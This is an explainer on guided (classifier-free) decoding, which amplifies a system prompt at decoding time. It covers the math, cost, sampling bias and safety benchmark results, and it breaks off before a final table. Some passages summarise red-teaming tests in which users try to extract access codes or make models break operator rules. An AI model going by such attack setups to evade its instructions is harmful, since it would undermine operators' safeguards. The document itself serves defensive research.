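# The costs of strengthening instructions at decoding time in language models

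## What does it mean to amplify an instruction while a model is writing?

Guided decoding is a way to make a language model follow an instruction more strongly without retraining it. For roughly each word of its reply, the model makes two predictions, one with the instruction and one without it or with a different instruction in its place. The difference between the two predictions shows what the instruction contributes. Guided decoding enlarges this difference, then picks the next word from the exaggerated prediction.

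Image generators have used the same principle for years, under the name classifier-free guidance. *Generative Models* (2026) reports that stronger guidance makes pictures match the user's description more closely but also makes them less varied. In language models, an obvious use is safety. An operator (the business or person who deploys the model) could strengthen a rule that the model would otherwise sometimes ignore. Few experiments measure both the gain in safety and the resulting loss of helpfulness, reasoning ability, variety or well-calibrated confidence.

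### How a model chooses the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it processes all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

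A decoding method then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Random sampling draws in proportion to probability, so a token with probability 0.2 is picked about one time in five. Operators can adjust the randomness with a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Values above 1 flatten the probabilities, and values below 1 sharpen them. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), points out that greedy decoding tends to give repetitive text, while sampling gives more natural variety. The model then runs again with the chosen token added to the text.

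### Why operators want a stronger system prompt

Operators steer a chat model mainly through the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. These instructions are supposed to hold for the whole conversation and override anything that conflicts with them. Models learn this priority imperfectly in training, and no code enforces it.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example in which a system prompt restricts the assistant to writing sales emails. A user who can't cancel an Apple TV subscription asks for a cold email to Tim Cook, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, writes it despite the restriction. The researchers also added between 1 and 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game, each requiring particular words under a particular condition. As the number of rules grew, the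 pass rates of all five models they tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, fell towards zero, even though none of the users' messages was adversarial or contradicted the rules. The real system prompts they collected from two public sites contained an average of 5.1 such rules.

Those models date from early 2025, but later benchmarks still show the weakness. In *SEQUOR* (2026), which simulates long conversations, models follow instructions less accurately as the conversation grows, even when they are given only one instruction. *MedMT-Bench* (2026) uses 400 medical conversations averaging 22 turns, and no model tested on it reached 60% accuracy.

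An operator can reword the system prompt to describe a behaviour, but the wording doesn't set how firmly the model should hold to it. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that is told to play a six-year-old but still answers 1,538 degrees Celsius when asked for the melting point of iron. Training a separate model for each role would fix this but would be expensive. They instead propose an adjustable setting for how strongly the model follows the instruction.

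### The guided rule

The dial is a single number, the guidance strength γ (gamma). Write p_instr for the probability the model gives a token when it has the instruction, and p_ref for the probability it gives the same token under a reference prompt, the prompt that serves as the baseline. The rule is:

log p_γ = log p_ref + γ (log p_instr − log p_ref) + constant

The constant makes the new probabilities sum to one. At γ = 0 the rule gives the reference prediction, and at γ = 1 it gives ordinary decoding with the instruction. Above 1 it extrapolates. At γ = 2, for example, the result is twice as far from the reference as the instructed prediction is, in the same direction.

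Each token therefore takes two passes through the model. The software runs the conversation once with each prompt, combines the two sets of logits and picks a token. It then appends that token to both copies of the conversation, so the two runs continue the same reply.

A rearrangement makes the effect easier to see:

p_γ is proportional to p_instr × (p_instr / p_ref)^(γ − 1)

Each unit increase in γ multiplies a token's weight by the ratio of its probability under the instruction to its probability under the reference. Suppose the instruction is an operator's safety prompt and the reference is a default system prompt. A user makes a questionable request, and the reply can begin with "Sorry", "Sure" or "The".

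| First token | With safety prompt (γ = 1) | With default prompt | Ratio | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Sure | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| The | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

For "Sorry" at γ = 2, the weight is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The weights of "Sure" and "The" are about 0.36 and 0.2, and dividing each weight by their total, 1.46, gives the column in the table. The safety prompt alone had tripled the chance of "Sorry", but "Sure" was still the most likely word, so the model would have complied under greedy decoding. At γ = 2, it refuses because "Sorry" is now the most likely word.

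Guidance can also lower the probability of tokens that the instruction has no bearing on. The safety prompt did not change the probability of "The", but guidance reduces it from 0.2 to 0.06 because "Sorry" takes up so much of the total.

### Stray tokens and the plausibility threshold

Suppose there is also a fourth token that makes no sense here, perhaps a scrap of computer code. It has probability 0.001 with the safety prompt and 0.00001 with the default one, a ratio of 100. (The other three probabilities shrink by too little to matter.) At γ = 2 its unnormalised weight is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so about one sampled reply in sixteen would begin with it. At γ = 3 its weight is 10, against 2.7 for "Sorry", and its probability is about three quarters. It becomes more likely than "Sorry" at a γ of roughly 2.6.

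The rule can fail because it works on ratios, and the ratio between two tiny probabilities can be enormous for reasons unrelated to the instruction. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from comparing a large model with a small one. In a passage about where and when someone was born, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion. The small model gave it a probability tens of thousands of times lower, so it scored higher than any sensible continuation.

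Their remedy is a plausibility threshold. Before applying the contrast, the software discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction, in their case one tenth, of the top token's probability. In guided decoding, these probabilities come from the instructed prediction. In the example, the top token is "Sure" at 0.5, so the cutoff is 0.05, which removes the stray token and keeps the other three.

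The threshold also fixes a less obvious problem. After "unic", both of Li and colleagues' models give about 99% probability to the fragment that completes "unicorn". Because the models agree, the contrast gives that fragment a score near zero, and a worse token can score higher. The threshold removes every other candidate, so the correct fragment is chosen regardless of its contrast score.

This protection has a drawback for safety, because guidance with a threshold of one tenth can promote a refusal only if its first token is already at least a tenth as likely as the top token. Suppose the safety prompt raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.005 to 0.05, while "Sure" stands at 0.93. Unfiltered guidance at γ = 3 would rank "Sorry" first, because the prompt has made it ten times more likely. But the cutoff is 0.093, a tenth of the probability of "Sure", so the threshold removes "Sorry" before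 the contrast is applied.

Researchers differ on whether and how to filter tokens. Mu and colleagues use the threshold, set at one tenth, and report modest gains from it. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) keeps the ten tokens with the highest instructed logits, which is simpler but can let a stray token through when the model has only one or two sensible options. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents a safety method whose pseudocode ranks the whole vocabulary with no filter.

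### What to subtract

The reference prompt decides what the dial controls. Whatever the two prompts have in common cancels out, and guidance amplifies only what is left.

With an empty reference, only the user's message and the reply so far cancel out. Guidance then amplifies everything the system prompt does, including its tone, subject and preferred format as well as its safety rules. Kim and colleagues use a similar reference, with a neutral placeholder in place of the system prompt.

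Dong and colleagues subtract the prediction under a stock prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", so the method amplifies only the ways the operator's prompt departs from ordinary assistant behaviour. Mu and colleagues isolate a smaller part of the prompt in one test, where the model hosts a guessing game whose answer is "submarine", under rules that include not repeating the answer. Their reference prompt keeps the description of the game but omits the rules, so the two predictions differ only because of the rules.

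An opposite reference describes the behaviour the operator wants to prevent. Zhong and colleagues rewrite a standard safety prompt to ask for unhelpful, dishonest and unsafe answers, then subtract the resulting prediction. Dong and colleagues also try this on assistants that should stay within one field, using a reference prompt that describes an assistant that answers every question regardless of its role.

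Zhong and colleagues compared several references on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, averaging its accuracy over three sets of multiple-choice safety questions. Ordinary decoding scored 61.8. The opposite prompt raised this to 63.6, while an empty reference lowered it to 60.0. A nonsense prompt about a somersaulting juggler reached 62.6, so some of the benefit may have little to do with the reference being unsafe. These differences are only a point or two, on one small model. Another check gave better support for opposite prompts, finding that the more such a prompt damaged safety when the model obeyed it, the more safety improved when they subtracted it.

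### Where the method came from, and its several notations

Amplifying an instruction draws on two lines of work, one of which began with contrasts between separate models. In 2022, Li and colleagues paired OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), with a 125-million-parameter model from the same family. Small models repeat themselves and become incoherent more often than large ones, so subtracting the small model's prediction from the large model's removes some of these faults from the large model's text. Li and colleagues named this method contrastive decoding, and researchers now also use the name for contrasts between two prompts.

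The other line comes from diffusion models, image generators that turn noise into a picture in many small steps. An early method of guiding them used a separate classifier, a program that scores how well a half-finished picture fits the description. *Generative Models* credits Ho and Salimans, in 2022, with the version that needs no separate classifier, and lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the systems that adopted it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a description given a picture is proportional to p(picture | description) / p(picture). A single generator can estimate both terms and so act as its own classifier, which is why the method is called "classifier-free".

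Sanchez, Fan and colleagues applied this method to text in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023). An image model has to learn to work without a description, through training that randomly blanks it out, but a language model can already continue a text with or without its opening. For chatbots, Sanchez, Fan and colleagues used the default system prompt as the reference and an edited version, such as one asking for a sad response, as the instruction. Zhong and colleagues applied the contrast between system prompts to safety in 2024, Mu and colleagues tested it on operators' rules in 2025, and Dong and colleagues and Kim and colleagues each returned to it in 2026.

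Unfortunately almost everyone writes the formula differently. In the table, z stands for a logit.

| Work | Rule as written | On the γ scale | Settings used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez and colleagues | z_ref + γ(z_instr − z_ref) | γ | 1 to 6 for chatbots |
| Mu and colleagues | the same, plus the threshold | γ | 1 to 2 |
| Dong and colleagues | z_instr + α(z_instr − z_ref) | γ = 1 + α | α = 1 and 2, so γ = 2 and 3 |
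| Kim and colleagues | z_instr + λ(z_instr − z_ref), plus a learned reward | γ = 1 + λ | λ = 2, so γ = 3 |
| Zhong and colleagues | z_instr − αz_ref | γ = 1/(1 − α) | α = 0.5 and 0.7, so γ = 2 and about 3.3 |

Dividing the standard rule, γz_instr − (γ − 1)z_ref, by γ gives Zhong and colleagues' rule, z_instr − αz_ref, where α = (γ − 1)/γ. Their logits are therefore the standard guided logits multiplied by 1 − α. This scaling doesn't affect the greedy decoding they use, because the same token keeps the highest logit. Under random sampling, it would change the token probabilities, and at α = 0.5 it would have the same effect as a temperature of 2.

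Their scale also makes it hard to see how quickly guidance grows. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 raises γ from 2 to 10, and at α = 1, γ is infinite and only the contrast affects the score. Li and colleagues' original score is this limiting case, which helps explain why they needed a threshold. Zhong and colleagues tried α values up to 1.1, beyond the point where γ becomes infinite, and found that safety got worse there.

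### The price of a second pass

Guidance is routine in image generation, but *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that few language-model systems use it when generating text. The extra computation may be part of the reason. Kim and colleagues timed the contrast alone on a model of 1.5 billion parameters and found that it took 49.1 milliseconds per token, 2.02 times as long as the 24.4 for ordinary decoding. Memory use rose only from 2.9 to 3.0 gigabytes, because both passes use the same copy of the model. Guidance also doubles the computation in image generators, according to *P-Guide* (2026), because it requires two evaluations of the network at every step. Li and colleagues' original method added much less computation, since its second pass used a model about a hundredth the size of the first.

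An operator with twice the computing budget could run a bigger model instead of using guidance. Sanchez and colleagues compared the two options on nine benchmarks, using older models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families. They found no significant difference between guidance and a model of twice the size on five benchmarks, while guidance did better on two and the bigger model on the other two. The five results without a significant difference don't show that the options are equal. The benchmarks were also mostly quizzes and sentence completions with no system prompt, so the comparison is of little help to an operator choosing between the two because a model ignores safety rules.

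The method also requires access to the logits, which is available to anyone running a model on their own machines and to companies that serve models to others, but not to customers who receive only finished text. For this reason, Dong and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download.

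## What does guided decoding actually sample from?

Guided decoding adjusts one token at a time, but the argument for it is about complete replies. By Bayes' rule, as in image generation, the ratio of a reply's probability with the instruction to its probability without it measures how strongly the reply points to the instruction. Ordinary decoding with the instruction multiplies the reply's probability without the instruction by this ratio once. Guidance at γ = 2 is supposed to multiply by it twice, making replies that clearly reflect the instruction more common.

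Write P for the probability of a whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The intended result is the tilted distribution:

P_tilt(text) is proportional to P_instr(text)^γ / P_ref(text)^(γ − 1)

Sanchez and colleagues set this distribution as their target and derive the token rule from it. The derivation has a mistake, and applying the rule token by token samples from a different distribution.

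### The normalisers that don't cancel

At each step the software divides the tokens' weights by their total, Z:

Z(text so far) = sum over tokens of p_instr^γ / p_ref^(γ − 1)

Multiplying the steps together gives the probability that guided decoding writes a particular text:

P_guided(text) = [P_instr(text)^γ / P_ref(text)^(γ − 1)] ÷ (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

The bracket is the tilted weight. Each Z depends on the tokens already chosen, so the product of the Zs divides this weight by different amounts for different texts. The two distributions would match if that product were the same for every text. Equation 6 of Sanchez and colleagues' paper drops the product as if it were constant, which is wrong except in special cases.

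*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the same point for a simpler method with no reference prompt. For guidance itself, an appendix to *Cola2* (2026) states that reweighting tokens does not automatically guarantee anything about the complete text. The mistake still appears in *Progress by Pieces* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025), which repeats the whole-sequence formula for token-by-token image generators a few lines after noting that it is generally incorrect for diffusion models.

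### A two-step example

Suppose replies are two tokens long and γ = 2. The first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5 under both prompts. The second token is C or D. After A, C has probability 0.9 and D has 0.1 under the instructed prompt, while each has 0.5 under the reference prompt. After B, C and D each have probability 0.5 under both prompts.

| Reply | With instruction | With reference | Tilted weight | Tilted probability | Guided decoding |
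|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| A D | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| B C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.25 |
| B D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.25 |

Guided decoding picks A half the time, because both prompts give the same probabilities for the first token and guidance has no difference to amplify. Under the tilted distribution, A comes first about 62% of the time, because replies that begin with A have a total weight of 0.82 and those that begin with B have 0.50. Guided decoding leaves out the factor Z at the second step, which is 1.64 after A and 1 after B.

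Z is never below 1, and it equals 1 only when the two prompts make identical predictions. So the tilted distribution favours openings after which the instruction will make a large difference, and guided decoding does not adjust for this. The gap between the two can grow quickly with length. If ten tokens in a row after A each had a Z of 1.64, the tilted distribution would give A a probability above 99%, while guided decoding would still choose A half the time.

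The rule partly accounts for how the text will continue. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (Peysakhovich and Berman, 2026) analyses models trained to write text with stated properties. In these models, the ratio for a token shows how much that token raises the chance that the finished text will have the property, assuming the unguided model writes the rest. The rule does not account for the fact that guidance will also steer the later tokens. In the example, a reply that begins with A can turn out very typical of the instruction (A C) or very untypical (A D). Under the reference prompt, these average out to no advantage over B. A guided continuation would nearly always choose C, but the first step doesn't take that into account.

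This limited foresight can be enough. Peysakhovich and Berman trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write molecules with specified chemical properties, then combined several guidance terms to pursue 24 goals. Guidance raised rewards about as much as a fairly long run of reinforcement learning did, with no loss of variety. But their model matched more than 95% of the requested properties before any guidance, so its ratios were unusually reliable. Guidance is harder with a chat model that only partly follows its system prompt.

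*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between token-by-token and whole-text sampling in ordinary language, using a related operation that multiplies the predictions from two prompts instead of dividing one by the other. The researchers gave GPT-2 the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", looking for people who are both. Multiplying token by token gave too much weight to generic endings like "a great guy", which fit neither prompt's purpose, because "a" is a likely next word under either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured "Carl Sagan". The researchers then scored 200 completions under a prompt that asked outright for a physicist and author. The whole-text scores had a correlation of 0.958 with these scores, and the token-by-token scores had one of 0.090, indistinguishable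 from zero. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 and this is a single pair of prompts, so the size of the gap may differ for other models and prompts.

### The reward hidden in the rule

If guided decoding doesn't sample from the tilted distribution, it is fair to ask what it does do. At a single step the answer is exact, and it needs one more definition. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q departs from a distribution p:

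D(q ‖ p) = sum over tokens of q × log(q / p)

It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. Now look for the next-token distribution q that maximises

(γ − 1) × E_q[log p_instr − log p_ref] − D(q ‖ p_instr)

where E_q means the average over tokens drawn from q. The first part is a reward for tokens that the instruction makes more likely, and the second is a penalty for straying from the instructed model. Written as a single sum, the objective is

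sum over tokens of q × [log(p_instr × (p_instr / p_ref)^(γ − 1)) − log q]

The expression inside the first logarithm is the token's guided weight, which equals Z × p_γ. The objective therefore simplifies to log Z − D(q ‖ p_γ). The divergence can't be negative, so the objective is largest when q = p_γ, which is the guided rule.

In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) prove a more general version for any weighted combination of models. They wanted to replace the Bayesian account, which they find unintuitive once the evidence is raised to a power. In their account, guidance keeps the output close to the instructed model and pushes it away from the reference model.

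The tilted distribution solves the same problem for complete texts, using the sum of all the token rewards, whereas guided decoding solves it separately at each step. In the two-step example, the tilted distribution scores 0.28 on the whole-text objective, compared with 0.25 for guided decoding.

Guided decoding rewards a token for being more likely under the instructed model than under the reference model, which is a problem for operators because such a token doesn't necessarily follow the instruction. Suppose a system prompt forbids stating doses of medicine. The model then writes more warnings and more advice to see a doctor, so those words are rewarded. A reply could get a high reward and still state the dose. A refusal that is equally likely under both prompts gets no reward, however well it follows the instruction.

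Dekoninck and colleagues' demonstrations show the effect of pursuing typicality, though the paper presents them as successes. The team asked Llama-2-Chat-13b, an older Meta model, for something interesting about pandas. With an instruction to be formal, it opened with "Certainly!" and called pandas fascinating creatures. At γ = 2, it began "Certainly, user" and gave the giant panda's Latin name. The team also subtracted an adult style from a childlike one at the equivalent of γ = 2.5, and the resulting fairy tale had a unicorn "that pooped ice cream". These are single samples, but they recognisably exaggerate what the prompts requested.

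Raising γ gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty, and a token's reward has no upper limit. In the earlier example, the scrap of code had a ratio of 100 and so a reward of 4.6, compared with 1.1 for "Sorry". A plausibility threshold blocks this kind of over-optimisation but, as Mu and colleagues acknowledge, departs from the probabilistic interpretation. A guided decoder with a threshold therefore doesn't sample from the tilted distribution, even for a one-token reply.

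### Why it is not just a lower temperature

Guidance often concentrates a model's probability on fewer tokens, as lowering the temperature does. Dividing the temperature by γ is the same as guiding against a reference that gives every token the same probability. Under a real reference prompt, some tokens are more likely than others, which changes the behaviour considerably.

Lowering the temperature can't change how the tokens rank by probability. In the earlier example, halving it raises "Sure" from 0.5 to 0.66 and cuts "Sorry" from 0.3 to 0.24, which makes the model more likely to comply. Guidance at γ = 2, by contrast, made "Sorry" the most likely token.

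Sanchez and colleagues report that guidance reduces entropy, meaning that it concentrates probability on fewer tokens. This is common but not guaranteed. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.95 under the default prompt and 0.8 under a safety prompt, with "Sorry" taking the rest. At γ = 2, "Sure" falls to about 0.46, so entropy rises and the model refuses roughly at random. At γ = 3, "Sure" falls to 0.15, and entropy drops again because most of the probability is now on "Sorry".

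Lowering the temperature at each token also differs from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compares low-temperature sampling with the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete text to a power α and normalises once. Suppose one opening has a 40% chance and a single possible continuation, and another has a 60% chance spread evenly over ten continuations. At α = 2, the power distribution chooses the first opening 82% of the time, while sampling at half the temperature chooses it 31% of the time. Karan and Du describe this difference as a built-in bias towards planning, because the power distribution favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations. Most of the recent work on sampling from whole-text targets concerns this distribution, so it is the best available guide to whether correcting the gap would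 be worthwhile.

### Correcting the gap, and the cost

The direct correction is to compute the missing look-ahead factor for each candidate token, which requires summing over every possible continuation. Even a rough estimate takes a lot of computation. In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, Ahmed and Singh (2026) consider a different look-ahead quantity, the entropy of the text to come. They note that the simple approach needs a pass through the model for every token in the vocabulary at every step, and they avoid most of that work by using bounds to rule out candidates that can't be selected.

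Sequential Monte Carlo is the more common approach. It writes many partial replies, called particles, in parallel and gives each a weight. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) describes a procedure that extends each particle by a token, updates its weight and then resamples, copying promising particles and dropping poor ones. If the guided rule proposes the tokens, the update multiplies each weight by Z, a number that ordinary guided decoding computes and then discards.

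With 100 particles in the two-step example, about 50 begin with A and 50 with B. At the second token, the software multiplies the weight of each A particle by 1.64 and leaves the B weights unchanged. The total weight is then about 82 for A and 50 for B, so resampling leaves about 62 particles with A and 38 with B, matching the tilted distribution. In longer texts the result is approximate, but it becomes exact as the number of particles goes to infinity.

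Chan and colleagues timed the method on a task of writing structured data. Llama 3.1 8B took 0.33 seconds per item with one prompt and 1.93 seconds with two prompts combined token by token. Their implementation was evidently slow, since Kim and colleagues measured only a doubling for the same kind of second pass. Sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with 10 particles and 19.54 seconds with 75. The improvements were modest. When Microsoft's Phi-4 sorted lists of words, multiplying two prompts token by token scored 26.2%, no better than the better prompt alone, and sequential Monte Carlo with 10 particles scored 28.5%.

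More worryingly, the method may not reach its target with any practical amount of compute. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, examined the sampler from *Power-SMC* (2026), which is meant to sample from the power distribution. They used 64 particles at α = 4. Within 64 tokens, a few particles held so much of the weight that the set was equivalent to only about 8 equally weighted ones, and by the end the particles shared just six distinct beginnings. This happens because differences in weight accumulate with every token. Guidance would have the same problem wherever Z varies between replies.

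The sampler improved mathematics scores, but apparently not by sampling accurately from its target. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.1% at low temperature and 70.6% with sequential Monte Carlo. A cruder method, which kept the four most probable of 16 partial replies every 64 tokens, scored 70.0%. Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution directly, which tracks the target much better. The instruction-tuned Qwen model gained three points over low temperature on MATH500, but Phi-3.5-mini did worse than with the flawed sampler. The base Qwen model began giving answers that were far too short, because every extra token lowers the probability of a text. Training on the guidance reward could in principle reach the tilted distribution too, but the main attraction of guided decoding is that it needs no retraining.

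The tilted distribution has the opposite length bias. Because Z is never below 1, the distribution favours replies that keep going where the prompts disagree. This may not suit safety instructions either. After "Sorry", both prompts will probably continue the refusal similarly, so Z stays near 1. After "Sure", the safety prompt may lead to a cautious answer and the default prompt to a blunt one. In the earlier example at γ = 2, "Sorry" had a weight of 0.9 and "Sure" had 0.36. Two tokens after "Sure" with a Z of 1.64 each would raise its weight to 0.96, making compliance the most likely opening again. That might be an improvement if the operator would accept a cautious answer, but the short-sighted method is safer if the rule called for a refusal.

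## How much better do models follow safety instructions?

Guidance usually makes a model follow its system prompt more closely, but the gain depends mainly on the model. Models that had little safety training or tended to neglect system prompts have gained ten points or more on some tests, while models that already followed their instructions well have gained at most a point or two. Few of these tests use safety rules like those an operator would write. Most either count refusals of plainly harmful questions or check whether the model follows rules about format and wording.

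### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

Sanchez and colleagues ran a human study using 1,740 random pairings of 25 system prompts and 46 user messages. GPT4All-J, a small open chatbot, answered each pairing twice, once with ordinary sampling and once with guidance at a random strength from 1 to 6. Volunteers weren't told which answer used guidance. They judged which answer better followed the system prompt and which better followed the user's message. The 71 volunteers cast 611 votes.

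Guidance worked best at γ = 3, where voters preferred the guided answer 75% of the time for following the system prompt. They preferred it 52% of the time for relevance to the user's request, so following the system prompt more closely did not make the answers less relevant. Relevance declined from γ = 4 onward.

Each strength received about 100 votes, so the 75% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. It is clearly above 50%, but which strength works best is less certain. The study also tested tone and style, not safety. In one of the paper's examples, the system prompt instructs the model to be enthusiastic and the user asks about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Ordinary sampling produced a flat summary, while the response with guidance at γ = 5 opened with "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test guidance against prompts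 written to override a model's alignment.

Zhong and colleagues tested safety with their opposite prompts as the reference and used greedy decoding throughout. ChatGPT judged the written answers, and human judges largely agreed with it on one set of 200 questions. The table gives the safety scores of two Alpaca models.

| Test | 7B, ordinary | 7B, guided | 13B, ordinary | 13B, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
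| DangerousQA (200 harmful questions) | 69.0 | 76.5 | 71.5 | 85.0 |
| HarmfulQA (1,960 harmful questions) | 66.7 | 75.5 | 60.3 | 74.3 |
| XSTest (200 unsafe requests) | 76.5 | 88.0 | 74.5 | 85.5 |
| CValues (1,712 multiple-choice questions) | 68.8 | 72.5 | 83.2 | 85.3 |

The largest gain was 14 points. On SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice safety questions, ten models gained only about one point on average.

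Guidance may have helped less on SafetyBench than on DangerousQA because it enlarges the difference that a prompt makes, and the safety prompt made almost no difference on SafetyBench. Without guidance, adding the prompt to Alpaca-7B raised its score on the English SafetyBench questions only from 59.9 to 60.2, but raised its DangerousQA score from 25 to 69. Guidance added another 7.5 points on DangerousQA, or 15 questions out of 200, much less than the 44 points that the prompt added.

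Models with less room for improvement gained less. On CValues, Qwen-chat-7B started at 89.2 and gained less than a tenth of a point. But safety training did not always remove the benefit. LLaMA2-chat-7B, which Meta had trained with human feedback, started at 75.8 and gained 3.7 points, as much as Alpaca-7B.

In *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the two prompts, aiming for a stronger contrast. These were "soft" prompts, strings of numbers that enter the model directly in place of words. ChatGPT wrote 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests, and a Llama 2 model without safety training answered each of them under a safe prompt, an opposite prompt and no prompt. The researchers then trained one soft prompt to make refusals of the unsafe requests more likely and the other to make compliance more likely. They also trained both prompts on the safe requests so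 that the model would keep answering those normally. Training the prompts took under three minutes per model and left the model's own parameters unchanged.

They tested seven models on sets of 100 harmful questions. The averages below compare the trained prompts with guidance from handwritten ones.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | Guided, empty reference | Guided, opposite reference | Guided, trained prompts |
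|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 77.1 | 83.7 | 83.0 | 91.4 |
| Malicious Instruct | 77.0 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 91.6 |
| HarmfulQA | 60.9 | 86.7 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| DangerousQA | 61.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 | 95.9 |

The paper reports 89.4 for the opposite reference on Malicious Instruct, but the seven scores behind that figure average 84.9. On a fifth set, Beaver Test, the starting score was 80.6, and guidance with handwritten prompts added only two or three points.

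Models with little or no safety training, which had more room for improvement, gained the most. The Llama 2 model without safety training went from 36 to 95 on HarmfulQA with the trained prompts. Vicuna-13B, which started at 99 on AdvBench, fell to 98. Some of the improvement in the last column may come from the trained safe prompt being better than the handwritten one, even without any contrast.

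Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published the method again at a conference in March 2026, in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*. They report much better safety than earlier decoding methods that need no training, with no loss of general ability.

### Rules that operators write

Mu and colleagues came closer to an operator's problem. They tested guidance on five benchmarks:

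- The handwritten RealGuardrails set has 239 user messages that either fit or conflict with a realistic system prompt. The request for a cold email to Tim Cook is one of them.
- The RealGuardrails distractors are 504 conversations padded with examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to draw the model away from its job.
- S-RULES consists of games and simple security tasks in which the user tries to get the model to break a rule. The guessing game about the submarine belongs to it.
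- TensorTrust comes from an online game in which players try to steal an access code from a model or get past it without the code. It also checks that the correct code still works.
- S-IFEval puts instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit, in the system prompt.

The table gives pass rates for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as Meta released it. S-RULES has two rows because Mu and colleagues tried two reference prompts on it, one with no system prompt and one that left out only the rules. One row gives the weaker results and the other gives the stronger.

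| Test | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | Best of ten strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 51.9 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Distractors | 63.3 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 78.8 |
| S-RULES, weaker reference | 62.3 | 61.8 | 60.7 | 63.0 |
| S-RULES, stronger reference | 62.3 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
| TensorTrust | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| S-IFEval | 66.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 77.2 |

The gains on the distractors and S-IFEval are well outside the margins of error. The other gains are less certain. On the handwritten set, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45.6 to 58.2 without guidance and from 51.5 to 64.0 at the best strength.

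Guidance helped most when the model had lost track of its instructions and least when a user was trying to get around them. Nobody contests the rules in S-IFEval, and the distractors mostly divert the model from them. In S-RULES, every scored message conflicts with a rule, and guidance did almost nothing. TensorTrust is a partial exception, with a gain of about five points despite its hostile messages. This pattern is discouraging for safety, since an operator's safety rules matter most when a user wants to break them.

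Mu and colleagues then repeated the test on a version of the model that they had trained further to follow system prompts.

| Test | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | Best of ten strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 66.5 | 66.1 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| Distractors | 81.3 | 82.1 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| S-RULES, stronger reference | 85.3 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| TensorTrust | 77.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| S-IFEval | 84.0 | 85.1 | 83.4 | 85.1 |

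Guidance added little here, and the trained model without guidance beat the original model with it on every test.

The paper's summary chart uses the strongest setting for each test, which makes the method look better than it would at a single fixed strength. The difference is small for the original model, where a strength of 1.7 comes within about a point of the best score on all five tests. It matters more for the trained model, where choosing the best of ten strengths separately for each test gives an average gain of 1.7 points, while a fixed strength of 1.5 gives 0.6 points. With gains this small, some of the 1.1-point difference is probably due to chance.

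The original model probably gained so much on S-IFEval because it had been giving the system prompt too little weight. Without guidance, it passed 66.6% of the cases with the instructions in the system prompt and 77.9% with the same instructions at the start of the user's message, so it could follow them. Guidance raised the system-prompt score to as much as 77.2%, closing nearly the whole gap. Moving the instructions to the user's message would have helped as much without a second pass, but a safety rule there has no priority over anything else the user writes.

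### Instructions that a program can check

Dong and colleagues ran a similar test on five models. They started from IFEval, the benchmark behind S-IFEval, and had GPT-4o split each task into a system prompt containing the constraints and a user message containing the request. Splitting the tasks barely changed the scores. They used a default assistant prompt as the reference and decoded greedily (temperature zero). The table gives strict accuracy.

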